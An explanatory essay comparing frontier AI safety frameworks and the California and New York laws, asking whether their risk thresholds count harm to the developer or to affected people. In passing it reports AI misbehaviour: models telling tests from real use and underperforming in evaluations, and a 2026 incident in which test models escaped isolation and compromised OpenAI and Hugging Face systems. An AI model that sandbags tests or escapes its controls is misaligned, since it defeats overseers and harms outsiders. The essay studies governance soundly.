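# Whose harms count in frontier AI risk frameworks: the developer's or those of the people affected

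## What frontier safety frameworks are and two meanings of risk

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models explains how it tests them for severe dangers and what it will do if a model has a dangerous ability. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) it counted twelve companies with such a document. The other nine were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

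Frontier safety frameworks are deliberately narrow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes their subject as large-scale risks to public safety and national security in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum holds that a danger belongs in a framework when the model adds something that existing tools do not offer, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be immediate or irreversible. In practice, the frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research or act against their operators' intentions. Companies deal with other harms elsewhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) refers readers to the company's Usage Policy and its research on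 societal impacts for concerns short of catastrophe. The absence of a harm from a framework is therefore weak evidence that the company ignores it.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps, illustrated here with biological weapons. The developer starts with a threat model, a description of how somebody could use an AI model to cause a disaster. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts may start with a disaster, such as the release of a pathogen, and ask what an AI model would contribute to it, or they may start with an ability that models have or will soon have and ask who might misuse it. They draw on forecasts, expert workshops and tabletop exercises. The result is a fairly concrete scenario, such as a small group with little training using a model to get through laboratory work that it could not otherwise manage.

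The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a described level of model ability that triggers safeguards, further review or a halt. The threshold concerns what a model can do, before anyone has come to harm. The Forum calls this structure "if-then": if a model has a given ability, the company must take a given action.

Developers next run evaluations, which test whether a model has reached the threshold. Microsoft first looks for early signs of a high-risk ability and runs deeper tests only where it finds them. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a model that underperforms in a test looks safer than it is. This has become harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside research, expert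 consultation, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents as further evidence.

A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft. Others govern how people use it, such as filters that block dangerous requests and special access for vetted users. Residual risk is the danger that remains after these measures, and the Forum describes a separate threshold for it that a model must satisfy before training or release goes ahead. Someone in the company then decides what to do. Under Meta's framework, the options are to release the model, not release it, or stop development.

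OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with a model called Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, the company concluded that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the rating required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI is therefore spending money on a danger that falls largely on other people, but this does not settle its motive, since a developer whose model enabled a major attack would also face lawsuits.

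Every later step depends on the threat model. If no threat model includes a harm, the developer sets no threshold, runs no tests and adds no safeguards for it, at least under the framework.

### From voluntary policies to legal duties

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes that framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability, matched each level to required safeguards called AI Safety Levels, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic modelled the AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle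 dangerous organisms. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in late 2023.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the text, which commits each signatory to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the companies also pledged not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

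Legislators then took up the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework must cover how they set thresholds for "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining tiers of systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act. If that is right, a few companies' choices in 2023 about which harms to cover may have shaped what the law now requires across the field.

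The legal duties have also led companies to publish more documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match the Californian and European requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance documents. Readers who want to know whose harm a company counts may need to read two documents and check the date of each, because the policies change. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on a further framework for safety cases, which are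 structured arguments from evidence about a system's risk.

### Risk to an organisation and risk of harm

All these documents are about managing risk, but most never define the word. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards and found that the companies tend to leave their definition implicit. This matters because the standards contain two definitions, which focus on different people.

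One meaning comes from ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guideline on risk management. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and a consequence is an outcome that affects objectives. The definition doesn't specify whose objectives these are, but the guideline's scope indicates that they are an organization's, since it covers "managing risk faced by organizations". The introduction to the 2009 edition explicitly mentioned the effect on "an organization's objectives", but ISO's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that the 2018 edition dropped that sentence.

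This definition can cover more than profit. An older ISO vocabulary, reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, lists financial, health and safety, and environmental goals as examples of objectives. An organisation can adopt "our product injures nobody" as an objective, and every injury then becomes an effect on its objectives, but it has to adopt that objective first. ISO (2022) acknowledges that particular disciplines may need to replace its general vocabulary with their own.

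Safety engineers have defined risk without reference to anyone's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which gives guidance to people who draft safety standards for products and systems, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines risk as the combination of how probable the harm is and how severe. The probability depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. An injured person therefore counts whether or not the manufacturer set itself a goal about injuries.

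A hypothetical case shows the difference. A man with chest pain describes his symptoms to a chatbot. The chatbot tells him that he has indigestion and doesn't need to see a doctor. He is having a heart attack, reaches hospital a day late, and survives with permanent damage to his heart.

| Loss | Who bears it | A risk under ISO 31000? | A harm under Guide 51? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages and legal fees | Company | Yes | No |
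| Customers who leave, hospitals that cancel contracts | Company | Yes | No |
| A regulator's investigation | Company | Yes | No |
| Permanent heart damage | Patient | Only if the company has made users' health an objective, or through the losses above | Yes |
| Lost wages and hospital bills | Patient | Same condition, for users' finances | Not by themselves |
| Months of unpaid care | Patient's wife | Same condition, for users' families | Only if her own health suffers |

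Liability law is meant to make the company's losses rise and fall with the patient's, and they often do, but they can diverge. Suppose the chatbot answers ten million medical questions a month and one answer in a million puts somebody in hospital, so ten people a month. If one case in ten is traced to the company and costs it $500,000, its expected loss is 10 × 0.1 × $500,000, or $500,000 a month. Now the company adds a disclaimer that patients ignore but courts accept, and only one case in twenty costs it anything. Its expected loss halves to $250,000 a month, while ten people a month still go to hospital. A manager who tracks only risk to the company's finances would record a success. ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks safe design first, protective devices second, and information for users, such as this disclaimer, last, with an explicit rule that information must not replace the other two.

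At the scale that frontier frameworks deal with, a developer's losses can also understate the harm to others because a company cannot lose more than it has. A pandemic that began with an engineered pathogen could cause other people losses many times larger, and a count of the company's own losses would leave out the excess.

Guide 51's definition of harm leaves out discrimination, loss of privacy and purely financial loss, all of which an AI system can cause. The guide also allows tolerable risk, which is the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", and setting that level may take cost effectiveness into account. A framework could use Guide 51's definitions word for word and still leave the patient out, by covering only harms far larger than his.

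### Users, non-users and the public

"Affected people" here means anyone a model may harm who does not control its development. The patient is a user who chose the chatbot, could have read a warning, and can stop using it. ISO/IEC pays particular attention to vulnerable consumers, who are at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. The patient, who is frightened and in pain, at least comes close to fitting that description.

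Non-users are people whom the model harms when someone else uses it. If the man's wife or a nurse on a telephone helpline had typed in his symptoms, his injury would have been the same, but he would not have accepted any terms of service or seen a disclaimer. Guide 51's procedure for reducing risk covers such people in its first step, which is to identify the likely users and "others affected by the product".

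The wider public is affected when harm spreads beyond the people who could be identified beforehand, as in an epidemic or a power grid failure. Frontier frameworks mostly concern this kind of harm. Ordinary product safety protects the user, but in a threat model about weapons or cyberattacks the user is the attacker, and the victims may never have used the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes the contrast with aviation, where risk management aims mainly at unintentional failures. A framework can therefore focus on harm to outsiders and still do very little for the company's own customers.

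A definition of risk is thus too little to go on. Four questions, put to the wording of a framework, get further:

1. Who suffers the harm that the threshold describes? It may be the public, a user, a non-user or the company itself, whose stolen model weights are also a loss.
2. How large must the harm be? This is the severity bar, the smallest harm in deaths, injuries or money that falls within the document's scope. One damaged heart is a long way below a bar set for catastrophes.
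3. What may the developer weigh against the harm? Candidates include the model's benefits, the conduct of competitors, and marginal risk, meaning only the risk that the model adds to what would exist without it.
4. Who decides, and who is heard? The company may decide alone, take advice from experts, or give a voice to the people who would bear the harm. The Frontier Model Forum itself holds that the final judgement on acceptable trade-offs requires "inclusive public discourse".

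## Whose harm the published thresholds describe

Most capability thresholds describe an attacker and a task but don't specify who would be hurt. This is easiest to find in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists an "associated risk of severe harm" beside each threshold. Anthropic usually includes the harm in the threshold. Google and Meta start from the harms they want to prevent and work back to the abilities a model would need to cause them.

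OpenAI's thresholds may change, since the company is rewriting the document that contains them, which mostly dates back to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By the end of September OpenAI had not published a replacement and had rated Astra against the existing thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a plan to combine monitoring, alignment work and security measures across training and deployment. This would change when safeguards apply, but the announcement mentions no change to the list of harms.

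The other main texts are newer. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. Meta also announced its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The entries for Microsoft and xAI below summarise their 2025 frameworks. "Implied" marks a victim the harm would plainly reach but the developer does not name.

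| Developer and threshold | Capability | Harm it stands for | Who suffers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | More frequent terror attacks by non-state groups | The public (implied) |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or completes the whole process without human help | Millions of deaths and disruption of public life | The public |
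| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | More attacks; models that slip past OpenAI's own safeguards | Owners and users of attacked systems (implied); OpenAI |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or runs new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Catastrophe through military, industrial or OpenAI systems | The public (implied); OpenAI |
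| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | Matches a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | A possible start of accelerating progress | Nobody identified |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | Fully automates AI research | Oversight too weak to catch new risks, including loss of human control | Everybody (implied) |
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and use them | Catastrophic damage | The public (implied) |
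| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Replaces scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The public (implied) |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Could plausibly carry out sabotage, given wide access and some capacity for subterfuge | Much higher odds of a later global catastrophe | Everybody (implied) |
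| Anthropic: automated research | Replaces or dramatically speeds up large, top-tier research teams | Threats to international security, sudden shifts in global power | States and their populations (implied) |
| Google: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helps somebody prepare or carry out an attack | Severe harm | The public (implied) |
| Google: cyber | Helps somebody prepare or carry out a cyberattack | Severe harm | Owners and users of attacked systems (implied) |
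| Google: harmful manipulation | Manipulates people well enough for serious misuse | Large-scale harm | The people manipulated and those whom their actions affect (implied) |
| Google: machine learning research and misalignment | Advances AI research | A weaker ability to manage AI risks | Society |
| Meta: chemical and biological, cybersecurity, loss of control | Would substantially contribute to a scenario that could produce a catastrophe | A catastrophic outcome in one of the three areas | The public (implied) |
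| Microsoft: weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Gives attackers significant help, or does expert-level work alone | Weapons attacks, disruption of critical infrastructure | The public (implied) |
| xAI: malicious use, loss of control | Helps with weapons of mass destruction or large-scale violence, or escapes control | Serious injury to people, property or national security | The public |

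### Weapons and cyberattacks

The biological, chemical and cyber thresholds all appear to describe harm to outsiders, and the weapons thresholds clearly do. OpenAI writes of millions of deaths, and Anthropic compares the consequences of novel weapons with those of COVID-19. Neither company is describing a financial loss to itself, and the people killed in such an event might never have used a chatbot.

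OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the attackers far more carefully than the victims. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which without the model's help would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. Neither company distinguishes between victims, for instance by age, health or how well their country could respond. Some vagueness is unavoidable, since a developer cannot know where somebody will release a pathogen. But the thresholds count only total harm to the public, so two epidemics with the same death toll count equally, even if one kills only people who had no access to a hospital.

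Cyber thresholds fit the reading less well, because the capabilities they describe can protect outsiders as well as harm them. The harm OpenAI describes at its High level is a possible upset to the balance between attack and defence, and who gains from that depends on who uses the model first. A hospital's security team could use Astra's ability to find unknown flaws, and often its ability to exploit them, to repair its systems before a criminal gets in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can favour the people who protect systems.

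Users hardly appear as victims. Google's domain of harmful manipulation comes nearest, because the person a chatbot manipulates may well be its user. But Google treats the danger as misuse by somebody else and looks for large-scale harm, so one person whom a chatbot talks into a ruinous decision would not qualify. The definition of loss of control in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to covering harm to individuals. It includes autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, and each of these crimes can have a single victim. But OpenAI reserves that framework for severe harm.

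### AI research thresholds

The thresholds for AI research look more focused on the developers themselves, since they partly measure the companies' own staff and pace. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if automation has dramatically accelerated progress in AI.

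A company can measure a danger by its effects inside the company even when the danger threatens people outside it. Other groups may put more effort into drawing dangerous abilities out of a model than Google puts into testing for them, so Google's tests have to be conservative. But Google does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to use a model for machine learning research, so it treats the speed-up in its own research as useful evidence of what the model could do for others. Google's concern about this ability is that society may become less able to manage the risks of AI. Anthropic is concerned with international security, and OpenAI's Critical level concerns human control of the AI system.

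OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is harder to classify. In the column for harm, OpenAI writes that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate and that the company will need to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security by then, but it names no victim or injury. This could be an early warning of a danger to everybody. It could also be read as a productivity milestone with a security requirement attached, since security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI prescribes at this level.

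Companies that choose their own measures can also set different thresholds for the same danger. Anthropic's threshold for acceleration is a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, if the computing power used in training and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, the "effective scale" of models grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling that rate means two years of progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. One of OpenAI's two indicators for its Critical level is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The baselines differ, so nobody can compare the two figures exactly. Still, if automation tripled the pace of AI research and held it there, Anthropic would probably consider its threshold met, while OpenAI's indicator might not be met, even though people outside both companies would face the same danger.

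Anthropic's cost condition has a related weakness. A model that could do all of its researchers' work at ten times their cost would not meet the replacement test. That makes sense for an employer deciding whether to replace staff, but a government that wanted a military advantage might willingly pay ten times as much. The acceleration test might catch such a model, but only after someone had used it enough to speed up progress or had convincingly forecast that it would.

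### The developer's infrastructure and model weights

OpenAI is the only developer in the table that lists itself among the possible victims. At the Critical level for cybersecurity, it lists "OpenAI infrastructure" with military and industrial systems as targets where a hack could lead to catastrophe. The reason it gives at the High level implies that its computers matter because other people's safety depends on them. A model that can act on its own for long periods and bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk.

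An incident in the summer of 2026 makes the account more credible. During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. The same failure harmed both the developer and an outsider that had no part in the tests. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its research systems, at what it calls "great cost" and with delays to its research. The two interests can still differ, since a break-in that exposed only OpenAI's product plans would hurt OpenAI and few others.

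Model weights raise the same question more sharply. They are among the most valuable things a developer owns, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists them with training data and customer data as "critical assets". Theft would hurt the public in a different way. Somebody with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, without any of the safeguards that depend on the developer's control of the service, such as blocking requests, watching for suspicious use and closing accounts.

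The frameworks mostly tie protection of the weights to the danger they pose rather than to their price, which helps separate the interests of the people affected from the developer's. OpenAI requires its High standard of security controls when a model reaches a High capability threshold. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft of the weights will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Google recommends levels of security that match the model's abilities, but allows open release of the weights where it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. A company guarding only its property would have little reason to write such rules, although it might still give weights away for commercial reasons.

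Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for automated research. It argues that developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use the models to cause catastrophic harm, and it extends the necessary controls to the company's chief executive. This measure is hard to explain as asset protection, because it addresses harm that the developer's leadership could cause to the public. However, it is one of the industry-wide measures that Anthropic does not commit to taking alone.

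### What a threshold for the developer's losses would say

A company that wanted a threshold to protect only itself might write: "The model can produce content or take actions that expose the company to more than $1 billion in expected legal costs, fines and lost revenue." That company would rank copyright lawsuits among its main risks. It would guard a best-selling model even if the model were harmless. It would worry less if a court shifted liability to users, and it would take little interest in an attack that nobody could trace to its product.

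None of the thresholds in the table reads like this. If an insurer repaid every dollar that a developer lost through its models, a threshold for the developer's losses would have no purpose, but a threshold about millions of deaths would have as much purpose as before. In the mixed cases, most of the concern about model weights would remain, because the insurer's money would not bring a stolen model back under control. The concern about OpenAI's infrastructure would also remain, at least where OpenAI needs it to monitor dangerous models. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is still unclear, because the company names no loss.

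The wording of the thresholds is limited evidence of the companies' motives. Companies manage their legal and commercial risks in internal documents, and none would gain much by publishing a threshold in terms of its own losses. A developer that cared only about its survival might also write a rule against enabling mass deaths, since a disaster of that size could destroy it. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all tie their weapons thresholds to harm that would fall overwhelmingly on other people, so it is wrong to describe the published thresholds as protecting only the company.

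### Capability as a stand-in for harm

Developers measure capability as a stand-in for harm because they want to act before anyone is hurt, when there are no victims to count. Google analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and defines each critical level as the minimal set of abilities a model needs to cause it. Evaluation scores in turn stand in for those abilities, and OpenAI calls what its evaluations measure "proxies".

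A simple model shows how much the second substitution leaves out. The extra deaths that a model causes through biological attacks in a year are roughly:

attempts × added chance of success per attempt × deaths per successful attack

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups a year attempt an attack, that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, and that a successful attack kills 5,000 people. The added chance is 0.004, so the expected number of extra deaths is 20 × 0.004 × 5,000 = 400 a year. If 200 groups make the attempt, it is 4,000. Testers who measured only the model's ability would report the same result in both cases. A capability threshold mainly tracks how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success. The outcome depends just as much on the number of attackers and on whether the people under attack have vaccines, working hospitals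 or an early warning.

Developers do try to account for some of this. Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would contribute to a whole threat scenario, so they include the route to the harm. OpenAI reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also leans towards caution when the evidence is unclear. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, and it treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

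A capability threshold is poorly suited to harms that come from a model's mistakes. The man with chest pain was hurt because the chatbot did not recognise a heart attack, and he would have been safer with a more capable model. A test for dangerous abilities would not have flagged the chatbot's answer, which took no special skill to give. So even a framework with a much lower severity bar could miss harm like his if it still tested only for abilities. It would also need to include measurements of how often the model fails, and for whom.

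Developers also exclude some harms because they cannot measure them well enough. OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, it can construct or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for severe harm. It keeps nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate research category without a High or Critical threshold. A nuclear weapon could harm many people outside the company, but OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study the development of such weapons outside a classified setting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong." The objection is fair, although a threshold that nobody can measure would also give the people at risk little protection. Meta likewise sets aside some potentially catastrophic outcomes for further research until it can measure them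 rigorously.

Developers can also misjudge an ability they know how to measure. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped during the Hugging Face incident. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and an outside company suffered part of the harm from that error. Google tries to leave room for such mistakes with "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This margin helps if a developer is slightly wrong about a danger it has already thought of.

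### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies, including on whether developers look for dangers they have not thought of. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the whole process. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the graders' reasoning and a suggested improvement.

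Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could do much better by adopting existing practices. On risk identification, the median was 16%, and a company combining the best practices would have scored 47%.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks focus on preselected categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and lack a process for detecting new threats. This may matter more to affected people than the exact wording of a threshold. If a developer has no procedure for discovering that its model harms a group of people in an unexpected way, it will leave that group out of its threat models, on which every later step depends. Google's current framework takes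 a first step by committing the company to keep assessing whether there are other domains of severe risk.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment appears in writing, and they acknowledge that this does not establish its quality or whether the company keeps it. Scoring also involved judgement. The criteria follow a proposal that several of them had helped to write, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have all revised their frameworks since the study. More importantly for whose harm counts, the four dimensions measure how well a company manages the risks it has chosen. A company could score higher by specifying its process better without covering more of the people at risk.

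The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, also compares how companies identify risks. Its AI Safety Index has a wider scope, with 33 indicators in six domains by Stelling and colleagues' count. The institute grades current harms, one of these domains, separately from safety frameworks, so a company can do well on one and badly on the other. Harm to the man with chest pain is more likely to count under current harms.

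SaferAI's other major finding is that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk a company is prepared to accept. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should state its tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. A made-up example would be a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year that a company's models contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people. A company that does not state its tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot see that level or notice when it rises.

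## How large a harm must be before a framework acts

Few developers state how much risk they will accept, but some publish a minimum severity. This sets how large a harm must be for the developer to plan for it, without specifying a probability. People whose injuries fall below that minimum therefore depend on other rules.

| Document | People | Money | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Four other criteria for tracking a danger |
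| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | A single incident |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | A single incident in which the model acts in one of three ways |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No number | No number | "Existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples |

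The harm threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is about 40 times as high as California's for the number of people harmed and 200 times as high for monetary damage, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change the threshold, but OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November 2026.

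Anthropic declines to give a number. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and explicitly doesn't adopt any statute's definition. This is defensible because nobody can say how many dollars of damage correspond to a sudden shift in the global balance of power, one of the dangers that concern Anthropic. But an outsider cannot tell whether an attack that killed 1,000 people would qualify. Read literally, Anthropic's examples set the highest bar in the table. Its threshold for known chemical weapons suggests a lower bar, since such weapons are unlikely to destabilise the whole world.

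### California's definition and OpenAI's summary of it

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the numbers are only part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The deaths, injuries or losses must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
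- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the same numbers from the amended act, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the act uses the same definition as California's law.

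Both legislatures had earlier considered a threshold of 100 people. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes New York's original threshold as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. According to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 people.

The lower number did not make the Californian bill stricter overall. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill in several ways to answer its opponents. They excluded risks from information that is already public in much the same form, excluded lawful activity of the federal government, and decided that a fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property. If a developer's share price collapsed after an incident, its investors could lose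 billions without that loss counting towards a catastrophe. This separates investors' losses from harm to the public, but it also leaves out the savings of people who own shares in a company that a model attacked.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as its legal framework in California, shortens the definition, mentioning "greater than 50 fatalities" but omitting serious injuries. Suppose someone uses a model's help to release a chemical weapon in a railway station, killing 12 people and seriously injuring 70. The attack would be well over SB 53's threshold, which counts all 82 people, but below OpenAI's, which counts only the 12 deaths.

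This is probably careless drafting rather than an attempt to escape the law. OpenAI introduces the numbers as examples of what its definition includes, and elsewhere in the document it commits to managing catastrophic risks as the statute defines them. The committee made the same mistake in its synopsis of the bill, which gives the threshold as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". Still, OpenAI's employees may consult the company's document more often than the statute, and its numbers leave out people who survive with serious injuries.

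In other respects OpenAI's version is broader. Its cyber offence category covers a model that helps human attackers, whereas SB 53's cyberattack condition requires that the model act without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI also includes harmful manipulation, which is not among the statute's three conditions.

SB 53 sets a much lower bar for reporting. A developer has to tell the state within 15 days if even one person dies or suffers bodily injury because somebody stole or tampered with a frontier model's weights, or because the developer lost control of the model. The case of the man with chest pain would not qualify even here, because his bad advice came from a chatbot that was under control and had not been stolen.

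### Why OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two documents

Both companies added a second document to satisfy the new laws, though they could have rewritten their voluntary policies instead. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. It wants to keep the policy focused on its main measures against catastrophe rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation.

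OpenAI gives similar reasons. Its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from SB 53, and it doesn't depend on the law's threshold for computing power. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer found a way to train a dangerous model with fewer, the law would not apply to that model, but the Preparedness Framework still could.

The companies may also have a reason that neither mentions. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and forbids materially false statements about its compliance, with penalties of up to $1 million. If a company put all its goals in that framework, each one it missed could be a violation, so it has an incentive to promise little there and more elsewhere. A voluntary policy is also easier to change, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and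 July 2026. SB 53 still applies to voluntary documents in part, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

An attack that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but not severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. That gap could matter to the people at risk, but it has less effect in practice than its size implies, because OpenAI lowered the severity bar by a factor of about 40 and kept the same tests for dangerous abilities. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons in its legal document repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Keeping the same tests may be reasonable for weapons, since a model that helps a novice make a known toxin could contribute to 50 deaths or to 5,000. But a reader who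 saw only the lower severity bar might expect the company to act much earlier than it does.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability, with thresholds and required safeguards, only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A severe risk that fails any of the other four criteria doesn't qualify. OpenAI took these criteria partly from Meta's framework.

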